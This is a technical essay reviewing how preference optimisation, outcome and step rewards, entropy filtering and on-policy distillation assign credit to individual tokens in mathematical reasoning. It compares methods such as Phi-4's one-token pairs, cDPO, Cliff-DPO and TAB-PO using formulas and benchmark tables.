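The gradient raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount. It is zero for every other token in the vocabulary. In the algebra problem, the whole update would go to the plus and the minus, and the minus could only gain from it. (Spillover from other training examples could still lower it, since all positions share the same parameters.)

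Often neither token in a pair is a mistake. In one physics example from Phi-4's training data, the model has just written "Given" and is trained to choose "the" over "that". The text continues as "the vibrational frequency" in one case and "that the potential interactions" in the other. Neither is false, but the model was more likely to finish correctly after "the". In a programming example, the rejected token is closer to an ordinary error. The function has to link numbers where one is twice or a third of the other, and the two tokens are the variable names "other" and "num" at the start of a condition.

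The first round of DPO used about 250,000 pairs. Just over half came from multiple-choice questions, 31% from mathematics and 15% from programming. Another 3,000 pairs, or 1.2%, dealt with safety and with questions the model couldn't answer. These were presumably pairs of whole answers, so their share of the gradient may have been larger than 1.2%. A second round used about 850,000 pairs of whole answers, most of which GPT-4o had ranked for accuracy, style and detail. The team also tested the second round without the first:

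| Benchmark | After SFT | One-token pairs | Whole answers only | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ArenaHard (open questions, GPT-4 as judge) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

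One-token pairs had their clearest benefit on MATH, where they raised the score by 3.4 points. Training on whole answers alone raised it by 0.5 points, and adding the second round of training to the first made no difference. On GPQA, training on whole answers did nearly as well as training on single tokens, and the two rounds together did better than either alone.

These results show that training on one-token pairs works, but not that it works because the pairs target a single token. The two rounds used different questions, and the first chose the better answer by checking against known correct answers, while the second relied on GPT-4o's judgment, which also covered style. A fair comparison would train on whole answers to the first round's questions, with the same check for correctness. The gain of almost ten points on ArenaHard also suggests that the first round had some general effect,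 since choosing the right variable name shouldn't help much with open questions.

### Reducing the blame on harmless tokens

In cDPO, Lin and colleagues keep whole answers but weight the tokens of the rejected one. The preferred answer's gain stays as it is in DPO. The rejected answer's becomes

$$g_s(y_l) = \sum_t (1 - s_t)\,\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t})}$$

The score s_t comes from the two fine-tuned copies of the model and is low for suspicious tokens, so the fatal plus sign keeps nearly its full weight. Both copies should give the valid 5 after it a probability near 1, which makes its weight close to zero. Under plain DPO, the push against that 5 starts small, because 1 − p is small, but it grows as the 5 loses probability. The fixed weight prevents that growth. Lin's team left the preferred answer unweighted because they feared that favoring selected tokens in it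 would penalize other valid ones.

They trained Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Math. The average accuracies over the three models, in per cent, were:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| SFT | 70.1 | 30.9 |
| DPO | 70.5 | 29.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 71.3 | 30.5 |
| SFT, then TokenDPO | 71.7 | 30.8 |
| RPO | 75.4 | 32.3 |
| cDPO | 77.2 | 33.4 |

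RPO combines DPO with a cross-entropy loss on the preferred answer, which stops that answer's probability from falling. TokenDPO splits the DPO objective into a term for each token and limits how far the model can drift at each token. *TokenRatio* (2026) objects that TokenDPO and a similar method start from one preference between whole answers and only redistribute it over the tokens. Phi-4's pairs avoid this objection because the rollouts show how each token changes the chance of success.

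cDPO's lead over RPO is uneven. On GSM8K, it is 4.0 points for DeepSeek-Math but only 0.4 for Llama-3-8B and 1.1 for the 70-billion-parameter model. On MATH500, the lead is 0.2 points for DeepSeek-Math, or one problem out of 500. Lin's team trained cDPO with a learning rate of 0.00004 and the other preference methods with 0.00002, reasoning that weights below 1 shrink the update. But the preferred answer's tokens still have a weight of 1, so with the higher rate they get larger updates than in the other methods.

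It's also doubtful that cDPO works by concentrating on critical tokens. Suppose both copies give the wording in the pair of 1,000-token answers the same probabilities as the model does. The weights then raise the signs' share of the gradient only from 0.34% to 0.41%, because improbable wording keeps a weight of 0.7.

cDPO also pushes up the probability of any opening words the two answers share, and this effect may matter more. In plain DPO, the upward and downward pushes on those words cancel. In cDPO, the upward push has a weight of 1 and the downward push has a weight of 1 − s_t, which leaves a net upward push of s_t. cDPO therefore includes mild supervised fine-tuning on the shared opening, similar to what RPO adds deliberately. This fits Lin's training curves, in which correct solutions gained probability under both RPO and cDPO and lost it under DPO. Giving every token of the rejected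 answer the same reduced weight would test how much the choice of tokens contributes.

### Which cliff tokens are worth training on

Ko and colleagues also trained on single tokens, using a method they call Cliff-DPO. It targets cliff tokens, where the success probability drops by more than sampling noise should explain. They searched for cliffs in solutions to the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. At each cliff, they ran 64 rollouts from each of the model's ten most probable tokens, and paired every token that didn't cause a cliff with the one that did.

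They trained separately on each type of cliff: deterministic (a near-certain first choice), uncertain (a first choice with higher entropy) and sampled-off (a token other than the first choice). Averaged over GSM8K, GSM1K and MATH500, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | Before | DPO | cDPO | Deterministic cliffs | Uncertain cliffs | Sampled-off cliffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 69.7 | 71.8 | 69.6 | 71.7 | 70.2 |
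| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.6 | 34.7 | 37.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 56.7 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 61.5 |

The best type of cliff did about as well as cDPO on the largest model and about a point better on the other two, while training on far fewer tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on uncertain cliffs updated 20,848 token positions, compared with 3.2 million for cDPO. The count leaves out the rollouts needed to find the cliffs. None of the methods clearly helped the two Llama models on AIME, where they solve fewer than 1% of the problems.

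The comparison with plain DPO is less informative because Ko's team trained that baseline very lightly. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used 4,006 pairs in batches of 64, or 63 updates, at a learning rate of 0.000001. Their cDPO run made about 2,270 updates at 40 times that rate. They report that DPO got worse with Cliff-DPO's settings, but many other settings remain untried.

The success of sampled-off cliffs is puzzling at first. Ko and colleagues tested these three benchmarks with greedy decoding, so avoiding sampled-off tokens can't raise the score directly. The training must carry over to other places where a harmful token does come first. Their measurements on new problems support this. The table shows how far each kind of training lowered the average probability of uncertain cliff tokens, in percentage points:

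| Model | Trained on deterministic | Trained on uncertain | Trained on sampled-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 1.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.35 | 2.67 | 6.61 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.80 | 4.99 | 3.86 |

In both Llama models, the ranking in this table matches the ranking by accuracy. In Qwen3-0.6B, the two better types swap places, but they are close in both tables. These changes in probability are small, but they can still change the answer under greedy decoding. If the harmful token has a probability of 0.52 and the right one has 0.48, shifting three points from the harmful token to the right one changes which token is chosen.

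The number of training tokens explains part of the difference between types. Llama-3.2-1B had 47,266 tokens from sampled-off cliffs but 3,900 from deterministic ones. When Ko's team cut all three sets to the same size, the two better types led by about half a point on Llama-3.1-8B and one point on Qwen3-0.6B. On Llama-3.2-1B, deterministic cliffs gave the best results on GSM8K and GSM1K but the worst on MATH500.

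### Why near-certain errors barely move

Training on deterministic cliffs changed the probability of such tokens by at most 0.06 percentage points. Ko and colleagues conclude that the model's initial preference is too strong to overcome easily. But training moves a choice between two tokens in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the numbers look different on that scale.

If the plus sign has a probability of 0.99 and the minus sign has the rest, the minus sign's log-odds must rise by ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, for the two to be equally likely. The deterministic cliffs in these experiments had an average probability of 99.9%, which requires a shift of 6.9. The uncertain cliffs in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 56%, which requires a shift of only about 0.24.

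A small shift δ in log-odds changes the probability by roughly p(1 − p)δ, so the same shift has about 25 times less effect on the probability at 0.99 than at 0.5, and 250 times less at 0.999. In Qwen3-0.6B, the fall of 0.06 points from 99.9% corresponds to a shift of about 0.5, though rounding makes this very approximate. The uncertain cliffs fell from 63.0% to 58.0%, a shift of 0.21. Training therefore seems to have moved the near-certain tokens at least as far in log-odds as the others, but they needed a much larger shift, 6.9, to fall from 99.9% to 50%. At the same rate, that would take about 14 such runs.

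DPO's updates can also fade before the preferred token takes the lead, because its loss depends on how much the gap between the two tokens has changed since training began, regardless of which is now ahead. With β = 1, once the minus sign has gained 3 nats on a plus sign that started at 0.99, the updates have shrunk to a tenth of their initial size, but the plus sign still has a probability of 0.83. A smaller β delays this fading. Suppose that only the two signs compete and that the learning rates give every method the same initial update. Cross-entropy on the minus sign then closes the gap in 28 visits, while one-token DPO takes about 26 with β = 0.1 and about 260 with β = 1. Ko's team used 0.1, so their loss was not the main obstacle.

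All this could matter more as models grow, since the larger Qwen3 and Llama models had a higher share of deterministic cliffs. But most of these cliffs are probably false, because near-certain tokens can hardly lower the success probability. In another of Ko's experiments, the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B ranked the same token first at 44 of the 46 deterministic cliffs from Qwen3-8B, and in the reverse test the two models agreed at all 37. Ko and colleagues read this as a bias that the Qwen3 family shares. It also suggests that the cliffs are false, because the two models would be expected to agree on ordinary harmless tokens, such as a digit copied from the line above.

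False cliffs would explain the weak results more simply. If the supposed cliff token did no harm, the pair teaches the model to prefer an improbable token for no reason. Sampled-off cliffs seem more likely to be real. When Ko's team replaced 17 of them in Qwen3-8B's solutions with the model's first choice, the success probability rose in 15 cases.

The experiment therefore doesn't show how well one-token pairs correct a real confident mistake, such as a plus that the model writes 99% of the time. A search for drops in success rarely finds such mistakes, so a test would have to find them by substituting other tokens. It would then have to train on those pairs long enough to move the log-odds by at least 4.6.

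### Labels in structured records

Decisive tokens are easier to identify when the output has a fixed format. Fodeh and colleagues train models to turn text into JSON records, a format with named fields, brackets and quotation marks. In one task, the models label messages between patients and clinicians, and in the other, they extract terms and their relations from scientific abstracts. The tokens that determine whether a record is correct, such as labels, quoted passages and links, make up 20.0% of the output in the first task and 13.4% in the second. The rest is mostly punctuation and field names.

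The two answers in each of their preference pairs are nearly identical by design. The preferred answer is the correct set of records, and the rejected one is the same set with a single plausible error, such as a wrong label, a missing record or an incorrect link. To choose realistic errors, the team counted which labels a fine-tuned model confused on validation data and added cases that human experts had found ambiguous. When the two answers are this similar, DPO tends to lower the probability of the preferred one too.

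The paper's method, TAB-PO, adds a second loss to DPO, with a weight of one half. This loss is the average cross-entropy over the tokens of the preferred answer to which the model gives a probability below 0.87. Leaving out the more confident tokens keeps them from diluting the average. The loss also acts on uncertain tokens before the preferred and rejected answers first differ, where DPO's gradient is zero.

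The team compared the methods on six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives results for two of them as F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model finds:

| Model and task | SFT | DPO | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, detailed message labels | 69.6 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, scientific relations | 38.7 | 39.6 | 46.7 |
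| Llama-3.3-70B, detailed message labels | 80.1 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, scientific relations | 53.3 | 54.5 | 58.7 |

Across all models and measures, TAB-PO beat the best of six other preference methods in 39 of 42 comparisons. Most of the benefit appears to come from the added cross-entropy. On the 3-billion-parameter model, also giving critical tokens extra weight in the preference loss raised the score for detailed labels by 1.5 points and for relations by only 0.4. Selecting only tokens with a probability below 0.25, instead of 0.87, cut the score for detailed labels from 78.1 to 48.6. That is far below the 70.7 of plain DPO, which has no added loss, so the settings of the two runs probably differed in other ways too. Supervised fine-tuning on the selected tokens without rejected answers would show whether the preference pairs are necessary.

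The selection rule suits records because their wording can vary little, so an uncertain token is usually a real decision about a label or a link. In worked mathematics, many uncertain tokens are only choices of wording. In the 1,000-token answer, the rule would select the sign, which has probability 0.2, along with all 199 wording tokens, which each have probability 0.3. The sign's share of the added loss's gradient would then be 0.57%, hardly more than its 0.54% share in ordinary fine-tuning.

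## Rewarding the final answer or each step

One-token preference pairs require finding the decisive token first, which usually takes a great many rollouts. An outcome reward avoids this search but gives every token in a solution the same credit or blame. Averaged over enough rollouts, it can still correct a single wrong sign among a thousand tokens.

### How one score reaches one token

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, give the usual form of the update, which multiplies every token's gradient by the answer's reward minus a baseline. At one position, the push on the logit of a candidate v is therefore

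$$(R-b)\,(\mathbb{1}[y=v]-p_v)$$

Here R is the reward, b the baseline (in GRPO, the group's mean reward), y the token the model wrote and p_v the probability of v. Let Q_v be the success probability after v, and V the success probability before the choice, which is the average of the Q values weighted by the token probabilities. Averaging the push over everything the model might write from this point gives

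$$\sum_u p_u\,(Q_u-b)\,(\mathbb{1}[u=v]-p_v) = p_v(Q_v-b)-p_v(V-b) = p_v\,(Q_v-V)$$

The baseline cancels, so a token gains probability if it leads to success more often than the average choice at that point, and loses probability if it leads to success less often.

Suppose the model writes the plus sign with probability 0.8 and never recovers from it, and writes the minus sign with probability 0.2 and then reaches the right answer 90% of the time. V is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The expected push is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.18) = 0.144 on the minus and −0.144 on the plus. If "Expand" and "Open" lead to success equally often, the expected push on each is zero, whatever their probabilities. DPO would push down the valid 5 after the plus sign, but here the expected push on it is also zero, because every continuation from there fails and the 5 is no worse than the alternatives.

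With only two candidates, the formula becomes p(1 − p) times the difference between their success probabilities. The gradient of dynamic fine-tuning is p(1 − p) alone, without the difference in success that it would need to tell a mistake from a synonym. Confident mistakes are still a problem, though. If the minus sign has a probability of 0.01, its expected push is 0.009, whereas supervised fine-tuning on a correct solution would give it 0.99.

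Rewarding only the final answer can also reinforce a wrong step that cancels a previous error. In an earlier version of the example, after writing the wrong plus sign in 3 − 2x + 2, the model sometimes wrote 1 − 2x on the next line. This doesn't follow, since the expression simplifies to 5 − 2x, but writing 1 leads to the correct answer more often than writing 5, so training reinforces it.

### The price in rollouts

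A push that averages zero across rollouts still moves the parameters in each one. Suppose each of the 199 wording tokens in the 1,000-token answer has a probability of 0.3 and, as in the earlier pessimistic assumption, they all act on the same parameter as the sign. Their combined push in one rollout then has a standard deviation of about 2.5, while the sign's average push is 0.144. After about 300 rollouts that reach this point, the sign's accumulated push equals the standard deviation of the accumulated wording push. The same calculation for supervised fine-tuning gave 65 answers. If the minus sign starts with a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the number of rollouts rises to nearly 5,000.

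GRPO has another problem when successes are rare, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. In the example, every answer fails in about 20% of groups of eight. If the minus sign's probability is 0.01, that rises to 93%.

### Marking the first wrong step

Step rewards are meant to reduce this noise by grading the working as well as the result. A step is usually a line or short paragraph, which is still much coarser than a token, but a grader that marks the line that contains the wrong sign narrows the search from a thousand tokens to perhaps twenty.

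Lightman and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2023. They trained a verifier, a second model that judges candidate solutions. In the outcome version, the verifier learned to predict whether the final answer was right, which software could check. In the process version, people checked every step and the verifier learned to predict their judgments. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the process version's advantage was about 8%, worth as much as an eightfold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning took about 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining, and the main expense was the human checking.

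Math-Shepherd, a dataset and method from 2024, replaced human step labels with labels based on rollouts. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that the method labels each step with an estimate of how often the model reaches the right answer from there. They object that a false step gets a good label if the model usually repairs it, and a valid step gets a bad label if the model can't finish the solution.

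Their own grader learns from final answers alone. It reads a solution and gives, after each step, the probability p_t that an error has occurred by then. Training has to combine these into one prediction about the whole solution. Taking the maximum seems the obvious choice, since one error is enough to spoil a solution, but in their preliminary tests the grader then learned to judge only at the last step and gave meaningless values before it. They used a softer version instead:

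$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

With α = 0.2 and step values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the result is 0.87, close to the maximum, but the first two steps still have some weight, so they get trained too. For small enough α, the best possible grader under this loss provably labels every step correctly. The proof assumes that error-free beginnings don't occur too much more often in failed solutions than in successful ones. On a problem the model never solves, every correct beginning ends in failure, so the assumption doesn't hold and rollout labels are useless.

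*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a related result for graders that write out their reasoning before predicting whether a solution is correct. If such a grader predicts well, its reasoning must contain information about the individual steps, unless a shortcut reveals the solution's correctness or the steps only loosely determine it.

### How well graders find the error

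The standard test is ProcessBench, in which experts marked the first wrong step of each mathematical solution or declared the whole solution correct. Only the first error counts, because it's often unclear whether a later step that builds on a false one is wrong. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a grader that never reports an error gets zero.

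Rollout labels do poorly on this test. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compared graders trained on the success probability after a step with graders trained on advantages, which measure how much a step changes it. The F1 scores were:

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 35.2 | 38.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 27.7 |
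| Advantage | 51.8 | 43.8 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 36.6 |

Advantages should do better, since they don't penalize a step for a problem that began earlier. Neither score is good, and both fall sharply on the two olympiad-level sets. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that the best overall grader in its comparison was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on large-scale step labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that even a grader trained without labels can beat a general model acting as judge, by 8 points of F1 on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench. It also found that locating errors is generally harder than recognizing correct solutions.

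Outside mathematics the graders are weaker still. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic. Dedicated step graders tended to overlook errors, while general language models tended to report errors that weren't there. This is partly because the task is hard. Three trained annotators marked each solution and, if they disagreed, argued for up to two rounds. Even so, all three agreed on only 72% to 92% of the retained solutions, depending on the field. The team discarded about 15% of solutions, some because the annotators reached no majority and others because they found no error in a solution whose answer was wrong.

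### Whether graders help in training

A grader can be useful for choosing among finished answers, one of the two uses Jia, Fang and colleagues tested, and still be a poor source of rewards. Choosing takes one judgment per answer. Reinforcement learning shifts the model toward whatever the grader rewards over thousands of updates, so the model can learn to make the kinds of errors the grader regularly overlooks. The tendency Sun and colleagues found in dedicated graders is therefore the more worrying one for training.

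It also matters what the reward for a step measures. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantage is a safe choice and that the success probability itself can be a bad one. For text, the reason is simple. The advantage of a step is the success probability after it minus the success probability before it, so over a whole answer the intermediate values cancel:

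$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(S_t - S_{t-1}) = S_T - S_0$$

S_T is the final result, 1 or 0, and S_0 is the same for every answer to the question, so rewarding advantages can't change which answers are best.

Now suppose a model chooses evenly between an elegant method and a plodding one. After the elegant method it succeeds half the time, because it takes the right next step half the time and that step guarantees the answer. After the plodding method it succeeds 80% of the time whatever it does next. The best plan is the elegant method with the right next step. If each step earns its success probability, however, that plan earns 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 and the plodding one earns 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. With advantages, the totals are 0.35 and 0.15, which is the right order. (Paying the success probability also rewards padding, since every extra harmless step earns another 0.8.)

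Models can get strong results in mathematics without step graders. The Qwen3 models in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, discussed below, learned from final answers alone. Where software can check the answer, a step grader is worth using only if its benefits outweigh its expense and its mistakes, and good scores on ProcessBench don't show that they do. Step graders are easier to justify where no reliable check of the result exists, but they also tend to be least reliable at finding errors in those fields.

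### Is step supervision fundamentally easier?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie argue that a learner loses only a modest amount of information by seeing just the final result. They assume that the total reward is the sum of the rewards for H steps, and that the learner has a fixed set of past attempts labelled only with their total rewards. The learner fits step rewards that add up to those totals, then trains on them as if they were real. They prove that this increases the data needed, compared with training on true step rewards, by at most a factor polynomial in H.

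When different attempts pass through the same states, the proof rules out fitted rewards that are too high on one step and too low on the next but happen to give the right totals. If many beginnings and many endings meet at one state, the data will contain different combinations of them, and errors that vary from one beginning to another will show up in some of the totals.

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the behaviour to be learned. Suppose there are 20 steps with two options each, the data were generated by coin flips, and the best policy always takes the first option. The best policy's complete path is then about a million times rarer in the data than under that policy. But if a state records only the step number, each of the policy's choices is just twice as rare, and the guarantee depends on this smaller ratio.

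In text, however, the state is everything written so far, so two answers that begin differently never reach the same state. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge, in their analysis of DPO, that for tokens the smaller ratio essentially becomes the larger one. The theorem then allows the required data to grow exponentially with length, so it doesn't resolve the case that matters most here. The comparison also leaves out the extra information a teacher gives by marking the first wrong line. It covers only the true step rewards, and if only the final answer is rewarded, these are zero until the end and revealing them adds nothing.

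Later papers found both small and enormous gaps:

- Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that collects its own data. When some fixed distribution covers all the relevant behaviour well, outcome rewards cost only about a factor of H more. But they also construct two-step problems with d unknown parameters that take roughly d² attempts with step rewards and exponentially many in d without them.
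- Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, return to fixed data. For summed rewards they prove that the cost is exactly one more factor of H, up to logarithms, compared with the known lower bound for step rewards. If success requires every step to be right, the learner may need about 2^H attempts.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides each attempt into m segments and scores each one. With summed scores, more segments hardly help. With yes-or-no scores, the bounds contain a factor of exp(H·r/2m), where r is the largest reward per step. If H·r is 10, going from one segment to five cuts this factor from 148 to 2.7.

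Ren and Xie's hard case resembles a lock with 20 switches that opens only when all are set correctly. Someone told which switches are right after the first try can open it on the second, but someone told only whether the lock opened will see almost nothing but failures. In that case, their bound requires at least 262,144 random attempts for even a modest guarantee.

A mathematical solution is more like a combination lock than a sum, because every step has to be right, and this favours step supervision. But outcome supervision needs exponentially many attempts only when successes are as rare as they are under random guessing, and a pretrained model doesn't guess at random. If it gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, 36% of its attempts succeed, so outcome rewards provide plenty of signal. At 50% per step, about one attempt in a million succeeds. So the theoretical results conflict less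 than their abstracts suggest, and for language models the main question is whether the model already solves the problem occasionally. If it never does, step labels could be very valuable, but they would have to come from people or a stronger model, because rollouts can't supply them and trained graders are weakest on hard problems.

### Training only on uncertain tokens

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* keeps the outcome reward and narrows the set of tokens it acts on. Its training method is DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In each batch, the software ranks the tokens by entropy and sets the gradient of the lower 80% to zero. The divisor stays the total number of tokens, so the remaining 20% get the same loss weights as before. The team trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and sampled 16 answers to each test question. Accuracies are in per cent, and the averages cover six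 benchmarks:

| Model | Average, all tokens | Average, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Answer length, all tokens | Answer length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 5,849 | 7,227 |

The gain of 11 points on AIME 2025 is about three problems out of 30, but it's striking that discarding four fifths of the gradients did no harm. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the lower 80% made it much worse. For the two larger models, keeping 10% was slightly worse than keeping 20%. The method also scored higher on Llama-3.1-8B, but both versions scored so low on AIME 2024 that the team calls the result less convincing.

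The formula for the expected push explains why most tokens aren't needed, but not why dropping them should help. Where one token has a probability above 0.99, no expected push can exceed 0.01. About half the tokens in the team's sample had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which implies even greater certainty. The team suggests that dropping them preserves exploration, since the models' overall entropy stayed higher during training. The answers also got longer, which may account for some of the gain.

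*What Broke & Why* (2026) measured where reinforcement learning had changed a model, using 2,048 tokens from 32 mathematics prompts. The 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70% of the change, and the top half accounted for 99.8%. This is weak evidence that training concentrates on the important tokens, because low-entropy tokens have probabilities near 0 or 1, which barely move under any small update.

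Entropy has the same weakness as low probability for finding decisive tokens. It measures how easily the model could have written something else, but not whether that would have changed the result, and the expected push depends on both. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's". An entropy filter flags this choice as a fork, although rollouts show it has no real effect. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most tokens used to plan the solution had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) knocked out tokens to identify those a model can't reason without, and found practically no correlation between these tokens and entropy on MATH500 (below 0.07 in absolute value).

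Errors can also occur at low-entropy tokens, and *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) describes some of these tokens as overconfident mistakes. The sign in the algebra problem, for example, has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so its entropy is 0.50 nats, below the 0.672 threshold for the top 20% in the Qwen3-8B sample. A choice between two tokens exceeds that threshold only if both have a probability between about 0.4 and 0.6, but a choice among five synonyms exceeds it easily. At that threshold, the filter would discard the sign, whose expected push is 0.144, and keep the synonyms, whose expected push is zero.

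## Scoring every token of the model's own answer

An entropy filter leaves fewer tokens for an outcome reward to act on, but each remaining token still gets the whole answer's grade. A separate score for each token would avoid this. If the plus sign in the algebra problem got a bad score and the other 39 tokens didn't, the model would need far fewer rollouts to learn which token to change. Such scores can come from a stronger model, the same model after it has seen a hint, or the gradients of a reward model, which judges whole answers.

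### A stronger model as the grader

In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) first samples an answer to a question. A stronger model (the teacher) then reads the answer and computes, at each position, its own probability for the token that the student wrote. The token's reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

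Here π_T is the teacher and π is the student. As in reinforcement learning, training makes tokens with high rewards more likely and tokens with low rewards less likely. The teacher doesn't generate any text, so scoring an answer takes a single pass through the network. Because the student generated the answer, the scores cover the student's own mistakes, which reference solutions don't contain.

Suppose the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.8 and the minus sign 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.01 and 0.99. The reward is −4.4 for the plus and +1.6 for the minus. The expected push on the minus sign's logit is 0.96, compared with 0.144 from the outcome reward. The training signal is also less noisy because a word's reward is zero wherever the student and the teacher give it the same probability. The teacher can still provide a signal when all the student's attempts at a question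 fail, whereas GRPO provides none.

However, the method trains the student on the teacher's word choices as well as its algebra. If the student opens with "Expand" 70% of the time and "Open" 30%, and the teacher's probabilities are reversed, the expected push towards "Open" is 0.36. That is more than a third of the push on the sign, although either word would do. With an outcome reward, the expected push towards "Open" would be zero.

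Confident mistakes are still hard to correct. If the minus sign has a probability of 0.01, the expected push is 0.09, which is ten times that of the outcome reward but only a tenth of what supervised fine-tuning would give. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) describes the same effect. If the student gives a token almost no probability, that probability hardly changes, even if the teacher gives it a high probability, because the change is proportional to the token's current probability.

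Thinking Machines gives an example in which the student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, was asked how many ice cubes were in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved it correctly. The largest penalties fell on tokens that opened the phrases that led to the student's error. The wrong final answer got no penalty, because it was entirely predictable from the text before it. For the same reason, the valid 5 after the mistaken plus sign should avoid the penalty it would get under DPO. This is only one example, though, and Thinking Machines reports no rollouts to check that the penalized tokens were the decisive ones.

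### Ten points in 150 steps

The essay's main experiment started with Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 60% on AIME 2024 after supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, on some 77,000 prompts, raised the score to 70%. By extrapolation, supervised fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. Distillation used about a ninth of the compute that this fine-tuning would have needed if the worked solutions already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to write them first.

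These ratios hold only if fine-tuning would have continued to improve at the same rate. The Qwen team's own comparison doesn't depend on this. Their model started at 55.0% on AIME 2024 and reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation instead.

The method evidently takes little compute, but these results don't show how much of the saving comes from grading tokens separately. The student also learns from a better model, which reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't provide. (The teacher in the essay's experiment was Qwen3-8B, a further-trained model of the same size as the student, although the compute figures assume a 32-billion-parameter teacher.) A cleaner test would keep the teacher but give every token the average grade of its answer.

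### Where a teacher's corrections help

In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the teacher's corrections directly by changing tokens in the student's answers without training the student. The student was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. The two preferred different next tokens at 14% of positions. The 20% of positions where their predictions differed most accounted for 94% of the distillation loss, though this doesn't show that the loss is concentrated on the tokens that matter.

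One experiment used 40 failed student answers to ten problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts and the student in none. Each trial inserted the teacher's token at one point where the two models disagreed, and the student continued from there. The student then succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% when it resampled from the same point without the teacher's token.

This result is an average over about 148 disagreements per answer, so it doesn't rule out decisive tokens. It would be the same if two of the 148 replacements turned certain failure into certain success and the others did nothing. Nothing the team measured predicted well which replacements would help. All their measures together had an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

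On 200 randomly chosen problems, the student alone scored 28.4%. About 23 random replacements per answer raised this to 36.1%. Roughly the same number of replacements, made where the two models' predictions differed most, raised the score by a further 18 points. With just four replacements per answer, at tokens to which the teacher assigned a probability below 1 in 100,000, the student scored 38.4%. Reaching 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%, took about 408 replacements, or 90% of all disagreements. A few corrections therefore help far more than the rest, but closing most of the gap between the two models takes many smaller ones.

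Training results also suggest that location matters. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (2026) describes a method for scientific reasoning that uses the teacher's judgments to select which tokens to distil. Accuracy fell when the researchers selected whole steps or whole answers instead, and fell most when they selected the same number of tokens at random.

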